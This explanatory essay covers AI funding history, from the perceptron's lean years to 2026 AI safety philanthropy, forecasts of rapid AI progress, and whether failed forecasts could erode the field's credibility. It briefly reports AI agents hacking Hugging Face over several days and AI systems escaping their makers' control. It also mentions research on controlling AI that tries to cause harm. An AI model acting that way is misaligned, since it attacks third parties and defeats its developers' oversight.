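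Ballatore and Natale object to the idea of a cycle. They argue that enthusiasts and sceptics have quarrelled since the 1950s, in good years and bad, and that the quarrel helps keep the idea of a thinking machine alive. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, which controversy has also sustained, though they note that parapsychology's results are far less impressive. This helps explain why the public never lost interest in AI for long, but grants can fall sharply even when the level of argument is steady.

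These critics are right that the image is misleading, because it suggests that every part of AI suffers at once and that recovery will follow, as spring does. Still, the collapse of the late 1980s was real for the companies that closed and the young researchers who could not find grants, whatever their colleagues called their work. "Winter" is a reasonable name for a fall in funding and interest for work under a particular label, but historians have to check separately what happened to the research.

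### Neural networks' lean years

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Researchers train it by adjusting the strength of the connections until it gives the right answers to a set of examples, instead of writing rules for it. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell built the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. It took the image from a 400-pixel camera, passed it through 512 adjustable connections and produced eight outputs.

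In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The simplest example is a unit with two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by adjustable weights, a and b, and answers "yes" if ax + by is greater than a threshold, t. No choice of weights will make it answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1:

- If both inputs are 0, the answer must be "no", so t must be at least 0.
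- If only one input is 1, the answer must be "yes", so a and b must each be greater than t.
- If both inputs are 1, the answer must be "no", so a + b must be no greater than t.

The last condition contradicts the others, because if t is not negative, two numbers that are each greater than t must add up to more than t.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a third can output 1 when only the first unit is active. Researchers already knew in the 1960s that networks with several layers could solve such problems, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", though they called this an important question to settle. Many readers concluded that the whole approach was worthless.

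The shortage of money began before the book was published, so the book did not start it. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before 1969. The group at the Stanford Research Institute moved to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group had trouble with its machines and found that its methods worked better in antennas and telephone systems.

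That left Rosenblatt. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Denicoff told Olazaran that his agency could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. But ARPA had chosen the rival approach of programming with symbols and rules.

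A Cornell colleague gave a different account at a tribute after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. He said Rosenblatt had been receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years earlier, and called him "a victim of the Mansfield amendment". Both accounts may be partly true. Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats and looking for a way to detect planets around other stars, so his total grants could have been much larger than his perceptron money. The navy dropped some projects because of the amendment, but the growth of American science funding had been slowing since about 1965, so the amendment at most added to a slowdown that had already begun.

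More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the same agency, thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the technology of the time. Both officials had an interest in defending their decisions, but later events support them on this. The training method of 1986 needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1970. Even with both, Bell Labs took about ten years to turn its research on handwritten digits into cheque-reading machines, which reached customers in 1996.

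The neglect did more harm to theory. How to train several layers was a mathematical problem, and a few small grants might have produced the answer years earlier. Students also stopped hearing about the subject. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely used of its time, never mentioned neural networks, and its main competitor dismissed them in two sentences in 1983. So few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s partly because funding was short, and so few newcomers joined them partly because of the book's reputation. Neither explains the whole wait for AlexNet, since the necessary computers and data did not exist.

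Overpromising only partly explains why neural networks lost funding. Minsky and Papert thought other researchers' claims for neural networks were wasting money, and they said this was part of their motive for writing *Perceptrons*. But they belonged to the competing camp, which kept ARPA's support even though its own promises were at least as bold.

### What grew during the slump

Twenty years later, the loss of faith in symbols and rules helped neural networks and other neglected ideas. Haigh argues that AI became more varied and interesting once it was out of fashion. Pearl's methods let programs reason from uncertain evidence, whereas earlier systems had mostly treated statements as true or false. The standard textbook of the 1990s gave probability a central place and included a chapter on neural networks. About a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision replaced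 two large general ones.

Language research changed the most. Like the Bakers' Dragon program, IBM's speech group relied on word statistics instead of handwritten rules of English. The group needed an enormous amount of text, and found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a large computer had to run overnight to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in most language research.

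The slump did not produce these ideas, which began before it. IBM's work started in the 1970s, Pearl was developing his approach by the mid-1980s, and the neural network paper appeared in the year that AI conferences were largest. Large companies paid for some of the most important work and did not think of all of it as AI. The slump probably made other researchers more willing to adopt methods from outside the old mainstream. It also made room for ideas that did not lead to much, such as artificial life, an attempt to found a general science of simulated organisms.

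The gain was real, but it does not make the slump worthwhile. The new methods survived because they had other funders or needed little money. An equally good idea that depended on the lost grants may have disappeared without a record.

### Why researchers promise so much

Sociologists who study expectations in science argue that large promises are part of how new fields raise money at all, so they would not be surprised that AI researchers exaggerated. Brown (2003) writes in *Hope Against Hype* that talking up biotechnology "prizes open the accounts of funding agencies and investors".

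*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* explains why supporters of a new technology make large promises. The technology has to compete with older ones that already work, and with other new ideas for the same public money. It has few results to show, so its supporters point to an urgent problem and present themselves as the people who can solve it. They may also need companies, regulators and investors to commit at about the same time, and a modest claim is unlikely to persuade them all.

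Some of the history of AI fits this well. Robert Cooper doubted that he could win money for Robert Kahn's open-ended research plan, but got it after adding three military machines and a Japanese threat. Rosenblatt, whose approach eventually succeeded, is an even better example. By Denicoff's account, he failed to raise more money partly because he promised too little and "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications.

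Some researchers didn't have to make bold claims to get funding. In the 1960s, ARPA gave large sums to its favourite laboratories, which had friends at the agency, without asking for specific results. IBM's speech researchers had a rich employer that wanted to sell computers. Researchers without such friends or such an employer probably did have to make bold claims.

This explains why people make large promises, but a larger promise is not necessarily better. The same essay suggests that wider claims provoke stronger opposition, and that a successful promise can shut out alternatives. It gives the example of genetically modified crops, whose promise drew research away from ecological farming. ARPA's commitment to symbols and rules may have similarly drawn research away from neural networks. *A Sociology of Expectations* also treats promises as essential to new ventures, but acknowledges that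 failed expectations have sometimes severely damaged the reputation of whole professions and industries.

Biotechnology is a useful comparison because its name, like AI's, covers many kinds of work. Its supporters popularised the label in the 1970s to attract resources, and later made promises about gene therapy. When gene therapy disappointed people, critics, joined by the US Food and Drug Administration, began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Supporters still made new promises with each new wave of techniques, including genomics and stem cells.

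Some fields survive disappointment better than others. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined gene therapy, internet telephony and materials that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures, and found that the pattern of hype varied a great deal. A field's ability to cope with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another, such as hopes for one treatment and hopes for medicine in general. The paper studied expectations, not budgets, so it does not establish that any of these fields overpromised and kept its money.

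The clearest example of funding continuing after a promise went unmet comes from AI itself. Japan's trade ministry followed the Fifth Generation project with Real World Computing, which was no less ambitious. The ministry wanted Japan to be strong in computing and had never depended on logic programming alone, so it could drop one approach and pay for others. This protected Japanese computing research as a whole but did little for the logic programmers at ICOT.

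## Who pays for AI safety work, and how much of the case rests on rapid progress

AI safety work depends mainly on a few rich donors, and one organisation expects to supply more than half of the philanthropic money in 2026. Most of the work they fund would be worth doing even if AI advanced slowly, but their spending has grown quickly partly because they expect very capable AI within a few years. A growing part of the money also depends on the share prices of AI companies.

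### The largest funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security, and training people for the field. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

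Manifund, which runs a website for public grant proposals, compares the main philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It updated the bulletin's figures on 1 November.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
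| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough. They include some money twice because one funder gives it to another, and Manifund counts more of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants than Coefficient Giving does. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54% on these figures, but the real change may be smaller. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers other causes.

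Counting donors instead of organisations makes the field look more concentrated. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Most of the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an earlier survey, identified the small number of funders as a risk.

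Some research groups would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving's funding. One is Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and has a new three-year grant of $68 million from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker in October 2026, apparently the first year's payment. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the two people who recommended the grant, did a study for the same funder in 2016 that examined Simon's and Minsky's forecasts.

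Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up a safety institute. ARPA funded its favourite laboratories with similar speed and trust in the 1960s, until new directors brought different priorities.

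### Companies and governments

AI companies pay for safety research by their own staff, but they generally don't publish what it costs. If a company employed 200 safety researchers at a cost of $1 million each per year, it would spend $200 million a year before paying for any computing time. Longview, which advises rich donors, hoped to direct that much in 2026.

Their support for outside researchers is easier to see. OpenAI has given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund's total at over £27 million, for about 60 projects. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time that it values at $250 million over five years.

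The British government runs the Alignment Project through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release. The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and the science ministry plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The ministry says this is enough to maintain current operations, although inflation will reduce what a flat budget can buy.

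The British institute's American counterpart, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The two bodies' combined budget is roughly a twentieth of what the philanthropic funders expect to give.

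The US centre may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request that would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 but cut that of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by 28%, excluding projects chosen by Congress. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

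DARPA is again among the funders. With the National Science Foundation, it is offering universities awards of about $1.5 million for research on understanding and controlling AI models.

### Which reasons need fast progress

Some arguments for AI safety rest on forecasts that something will happen by a given year. Others rest on claims about what would follow if AI reached a certain ability, whenever that happened. Still others rest on what AI can already do, such as help criminals break into computers. If there is no superhuman AI by 2030, only the forecasts will have failed.

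Coefficient Giving cites experts who think "transformative AI", AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, may arrive within the next few years. One of its teams plans specifically for that possibility, while its other AI teams prepare for a range of timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level). The head of its AI safety grantmaking is uncertain about these forecasts and thinks "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines".

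The forecasts therefore affect how fast Coefficient Giving spends more than whether it funds safety at all. If timelines lengthened, it would still have reason to support Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to cause harm, but it would have less reason to commit a year's money in a month. It would most likely cut its spending from the 2026 level, which could still hurt organisations that had hired staff based on that level.

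Coefficient Giving also wants to move quickly because it expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to grow before they can use the money well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for giving early, citing an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows large enough "in time". This argument again depends on forecasts of rapid progress, since the field would have longer to grow if powerful AI were decades away.

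Most of the other large funders describe aims without a deadline. The OpenAI Foundation's safety programme covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic works on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Tallinn wants governments to adopt liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. Some of these aims assume that AI will become much more capable, but none depends on that happening by a particular year.

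Governments are the funders that rely least on forecasts with specific dates. The AI Security Institute justifies its work by how fast AI is already improving and by ministers' need to understand the risks. NIST's budget request assigns the US centre to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for more money, arguing that testing and security research would help the United States keep its lead in AI.

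National security is a durable reason to fund a government office, but it doesn't guarantee that the office will work on safety. In its request, NIST also asks the centre to accelerate innovation and promote American "dominance" over foreign competitors. A future director could move money from testing to promotion without changing the centre's stated purpose, much as George Heilmeier redirected AI laboratories toward military problems.

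Real incidents give funders a reason to support safety work even if forecasts of rapid progress prove wrong. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate, and Coefficient Giving mentions this work in explaining its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

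### The dated forecasts

The best-known forecasts of rapid progress come from people who have worked at the leading AI companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

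The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to a summary on the website The Gentle Light, Sam Altman has named March 2028 as OpenAI's internal goal for an automated AI researcher, but said the company might miss it.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027. The automated coders then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, follows within the year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented this as plausible rather than as a confident prediction, and his own central estimate was already 2028, a year later than the title suggests.

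The AI 2027 forecasters moved their estimates later during 2025, and some news reports then gave the early 2030s as their date for automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their views had changed gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default in their online forecasting model, in place of Lifland's.

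Timelines then shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project shortened its timelines slightly in the following update.

Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks predictions of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, will arrive. Only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but all of those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates.

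This weakens a criticism in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 essay addressed to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The essay compared AGI forecasters to Elon Musk, who kept postponing the arrival of self-driving Teslas by a year. The warning was fair when most predicted dates were moving later, but a forecaster who moves dates both earlier and later is at least responding to evidence.

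### How the forecasts compare with AI in December 2026

Amodei's prediction about code was wrong as originally stated. When the six months ended, he said it was true on many teams at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. A year later it was true of Anthropic as a whole. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) takes the figure from the company's securities filing. Amodei missed by much less than Herbert Simon did on chess, but he had not limited his forecast to his own company.

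The remaining deadlines are close or still ahead. AI has matched or passed the best human mathematicians on some of the most famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which it helped to prove in November 2026, but it has not reached that standard in most disciplines. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

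AI has not replaced the people who build it either. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that pace continued, Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 could prove about right, but the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

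The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives more cautious forecasts. The institute asked when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, said 2047.

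These dates conflict with Kokotajlo's less than it seems, because automating one company's coding is far easier than outperforming skilled people in every office job. The main disagreement is about what follows automated coding. *AI 2027* assumes it would quickly lead to everything else, while the panel's dates allow for two decades of further work.

The panel also predicted near-term progress on a measure from the research group METR, which is the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. At the time of the survey, the best AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. By December 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day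 or more. Their success rate on those tasks may have been below 80%, but the panel's near-term forecasts now look too cautious.

So far, people predicting rapid AI progress have been more accurate about its direction than its timing. Their record is better than that of the early AI researchers, but funders remain exposed to forecasts that name 2027, because a prediction that is wrong by only two years can still fail publicly.

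### Donations in AI company shares

AI safety could lose money even if every forecast came true, because much of the new wealth that funders hope to attract consists of shares in AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money tied to those shares:

- **The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.** The company gave this fund 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
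- **Employees' pledges.** Staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by one estimate, and the company will add between one and three shares for each one pledged.
- **The founders' pledges.** The seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their personal stakes.

The first two commitments were together worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading. Four days later, after the share price fell, they were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what all the philanthropic funders together expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

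The value of the founders' pledges has moved just as sharply in the other direction. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued them in October at the price private investors had last paid. At the November offering price they were worth $112 billion, although the founders had not pledged any more shares. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable", so the founders can change their minds. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

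Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may instead give money directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Some of the rest may well go to safety. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours the cause. If 5% of the $144 billion went to safety over ten years, that would be $720 million a year, or $360 million if the share price halved.

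Most of the money hasn't moved yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities.

Existing funders have ties to the same companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large fundraising round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also invested. All four have since funded AI safety. These ties suggest that the long list of funders is less varied than it looks, though they don't show how much of the four investors' current wealth depends on Anthropic.

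Some organisations have tried to distance themselves from AI companies' money. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving now donates the shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants stay independent of those companies' profits. That removes a conflict of interest, but it cannot protect organisations that are expanding because they expect other donors to become rich.

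The critic of AGI forecasts thought in 2025 that safety funding would not run out if AI shares collapsed. The risk has grown since then, because Coefficient Giving is now helping organisations expand, partly in anticipation of the new money. Symbolics took a similar risk when it signed ten-year leases. If AI progress stalled, the shares might fall just as the forecasts failed, and safety groups would lose income when they most needed to defend their record. The shares could also fall for an unrelated reason, such as a cheaper competitor, and then even accurate forecasts would not protect the groups' income.

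### What safety work has already lost

The most sudden loss of funding followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February 2022, FTX had set up a charitable fund with AI safety among its main causes, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, after customers tried to withdraw money it did not have. The fund's staff resigned, many grantees never received the money the fund had promised them, and some had to return money they had already received. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

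Other losses came from changes in priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to solve the main problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. OpenAI dissolved it in less than one, when both its leaders left, so the team can't have lost support by missing its deadline. One of the leaders complained that safety had become less important than new products.

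In the United States, political changes have damaged the government centre's independence and staffing more than its small budget. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, but critics worry that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

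Smaller funds have closed or shrunk for more ordinary reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed the difficulty of making grants to individuals, companies and policy groups. A fund set up by the leading AI companies in 2023 has distributed most of its roughly $10 million and seems to be winding down. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money apparently never came.

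None of these losses seems to have followed a failed forecast, but that is only mildly reassuring because few of the famous deadlines have passed. Amodei's forecast of the share of code that AI would write failed in September 2025. Coefficient Giving nearly tripled its spending the next year, but no major funder had used that share to justify its grants. A failure to reach transformative AI within "the next few years" would test the funders' patience more directly, although Coefficient Giving has not said which year would count as too late.

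## Could AI safety lose its funding and credibility in the same way?

AI safety could lose support over forecasts that fail, and people close to the field have worried about this for years. They describe a sequence of four steps:

1. Well-known people tie their warnings about AI to particular years.
2. Some of those years pass without the event.
3. Opponents of AI regulation use the miss to discredit the whole field.
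4. Donors and politicians who don't want to look foolish withdraw their support.

Effective altruists discussed a version of this in 2023, soon after leading scientists and company heads began to warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction. They asked what would happen if AI capable of such harm were more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would hesitate to do so again, perhaps just as the danger became serious.

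Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a harsher charge in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that people who say powerful AI is close attract money and attention, which gives them a motive to say so whether or not it is true. This resembles Hans Moravec's account of how AI laboratories came to exaggerate. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 many forecasters predicted that powerful AI would arrive later than they had previously said, when an earlier date would have attracted more attention.

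*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people pause and reconsider their focus on doom if January 2028 feels "basically like it does today". The post complains that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money or recruiting others, while the emergency always seems imminent. It also speculates that some of the alarm comes from childhood trauma, but offers no real evidence for this.

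The first reply to the post objects that most people with short timelines expect powerful AI between about 2032 and 2037, so little change in AI by 2028 would not contradict them. This objection is fair to the forecasters, but the most famous forecasts are for 2027, and few politicians will check what the median forecaster thought. The post's condition will probably not be met anyway, because AI has already changed a great deal since mid-2025.

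### What the warnings said

Some warnings do have dates. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article from August 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". That puts the date at August 2027, but the wording is loose enough that his supporters and critics could argue about whether he was right whatever happens.

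Warnings that have already proved false are harder to find. Around the end of 2024, a public appeal on Twitter for specific, failed predictions of AI catastrophe produced none. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and many of them probably sympathised with AI safety. But the examples people usually cite are weak too. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the statement on extinction that many leading scientists signed two months later. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be judged wrong until 2043. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as disinformation, not about a global catastrophe.

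Proposals for strict rules may have done more harm than predictions have. In 2023 the Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict safety requirements for models trained with at least 10^23 calculations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold. The proposal did not predict that these models would cause harm, but people who hear that they could be so dangerous, and then use one to write emails, may trust the next proposal less.

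Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Garrison Lovely in an interview for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for AI safety was never about imminence. That is true of his own argument and of much of the work that donors fund, but not of the field as a whole. Tegmark's warning was plainly about imminence, and expectations of rapid progress are one reason donors have increased their spending so quickly.

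### What a false alarm should cost

A warning can be worth giving even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a disaster would cost a village 100 times as much as responding to a warning, and responding would prevent that loss. If the village responds to 99 false alarms and one real one, it breaks even, because the 100 responses cost as much as the disaster would have. Responding is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%.

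That calculation assumes the villagers keep responding. If each false alarm instead makes them 5% less likely to heed the next warning, the chance that they respond falls to 0.95^20, or about 36%, after 20 false alarms. After 99, the chance that they heed the real warning is about 0.6%.

Campaigners disagree about whether credibility gets used up in this way. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, argues that people should choose work that makes sense whatever the timeline. A reader asked her about Carl Shulman's concern that pushing for a pause in AI development too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. She replied that people need time to get used to the idea, and that more time and conversation would increase her movement's influence rather than use it up. That may well be true of a demand for a pause,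 but it is less convincing for a forecast that names a year, because the forecast can be proved wrong when that year passes.

A good forecaster can also look wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Events that this forecaster gives a 25% chance will fail to happen three times in four.

The miss should still reduce trust in the forecaster, by an amount that depends on the stated probability. Suppose a donor is equally inclined to trust this forecaster, who put the chance at 25%, and a sceptic who put it at 5%. They therefore gave 75% and 95% chances that nothing would happen. When nothing happens, the donor's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.95), or about 44%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to about 10%.

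Forecasters could abuse this defence by attaching a modest probability to every alarming claim and never admitting a mistake. A long record of forecasts makes that harder. If someone makes ten unrelated forecasts at 25% each and none comes true, either the forecaster was too alarmist or something with only a 6% chance has happened. AI safety doesn't yet have many such records, partly because its most important forecasts concern events that can happen only once.

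### The evidence from tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and studies of how people react have produced conflicting results.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter report that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

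In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people how they had reacted to a warning, which casualty figures can't show. They completed 804 telephone interviews soon after 17 weather events and compared the answers with each county's record of false alarms. Their results imply that when the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

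Strangely, people did not seem to know how often the warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although most of the areas had a false-alarm rate above 50%. They may have reacted to experiences they could not put a number on, or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure. The survey also had a response rate of only 11%.

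In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. But on average about 87% of warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, so there may have been too little variation for the surveys to detect an effect.

Repeated false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but nothing in these studies resembles a total collapse of trust. According to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a single false alarm usually doesn't weaken the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* (2026) reports that people largely remained willing to follow earthquake alerts after a false one, though they tolerated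 false missile alerts better.

People may give forecasters credit for near misses. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 people in the Kyushu region of Japan, most of whom considered a warning correct if the river reached a dangerous level or overflowed. People might similarly consider a warning about AI reasonable if a system escaped its developers' control without causing lasting damage.

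The comparison with weather has limits. Everyone knows that tornadoes exist, and sheltering from one takes a few minutes, whereas nobody has seen AI destroy a civilisation, and slowing its development could cost companies billions of dollars. Opponents of AI regulation also have good reason to collect failed predictions, while few people have an interest in publicising tornado forecasters' mistakes. Finally, a few large donors matter more to AI safety than the general public does, and no tornado study shows how professional grantmakers react to a failed prediction.

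### Whether a nearer date persuades people

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) found that forecasting nearer dates for AI generally did not make people more concerned about job losses. Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to receive no forecast. Nearer dates also did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. These results weaken one possible justification for giving dates, which is that they make the public take AI more seriously.

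UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that reading a forecast of AI disruption raised concern about unemployment somewhat when the three groups were combined, but didn't change which policies people supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest it may have seemed more believable than a claim that disruption was imminent.

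The experiment took place in March 2024, when AI was much less capable, and it concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. People might react differently to a warning about their lives. Still, the experiment gives campaigners little reason to think that naming an early year will win over the public, and early years are the most likely to prove wrong.

Forecasts are more useful to people making plans. One commenter replying to Elmore argued that donors need timelines to decide when to spend their money, and that campaigners need them to judge which politicians will be in office when the most important decisions arise. The commenter also thought careful forecasting had drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have focused on something else. If so, campaigners who avoid dates altogether may lose some of the people they most want to reach.

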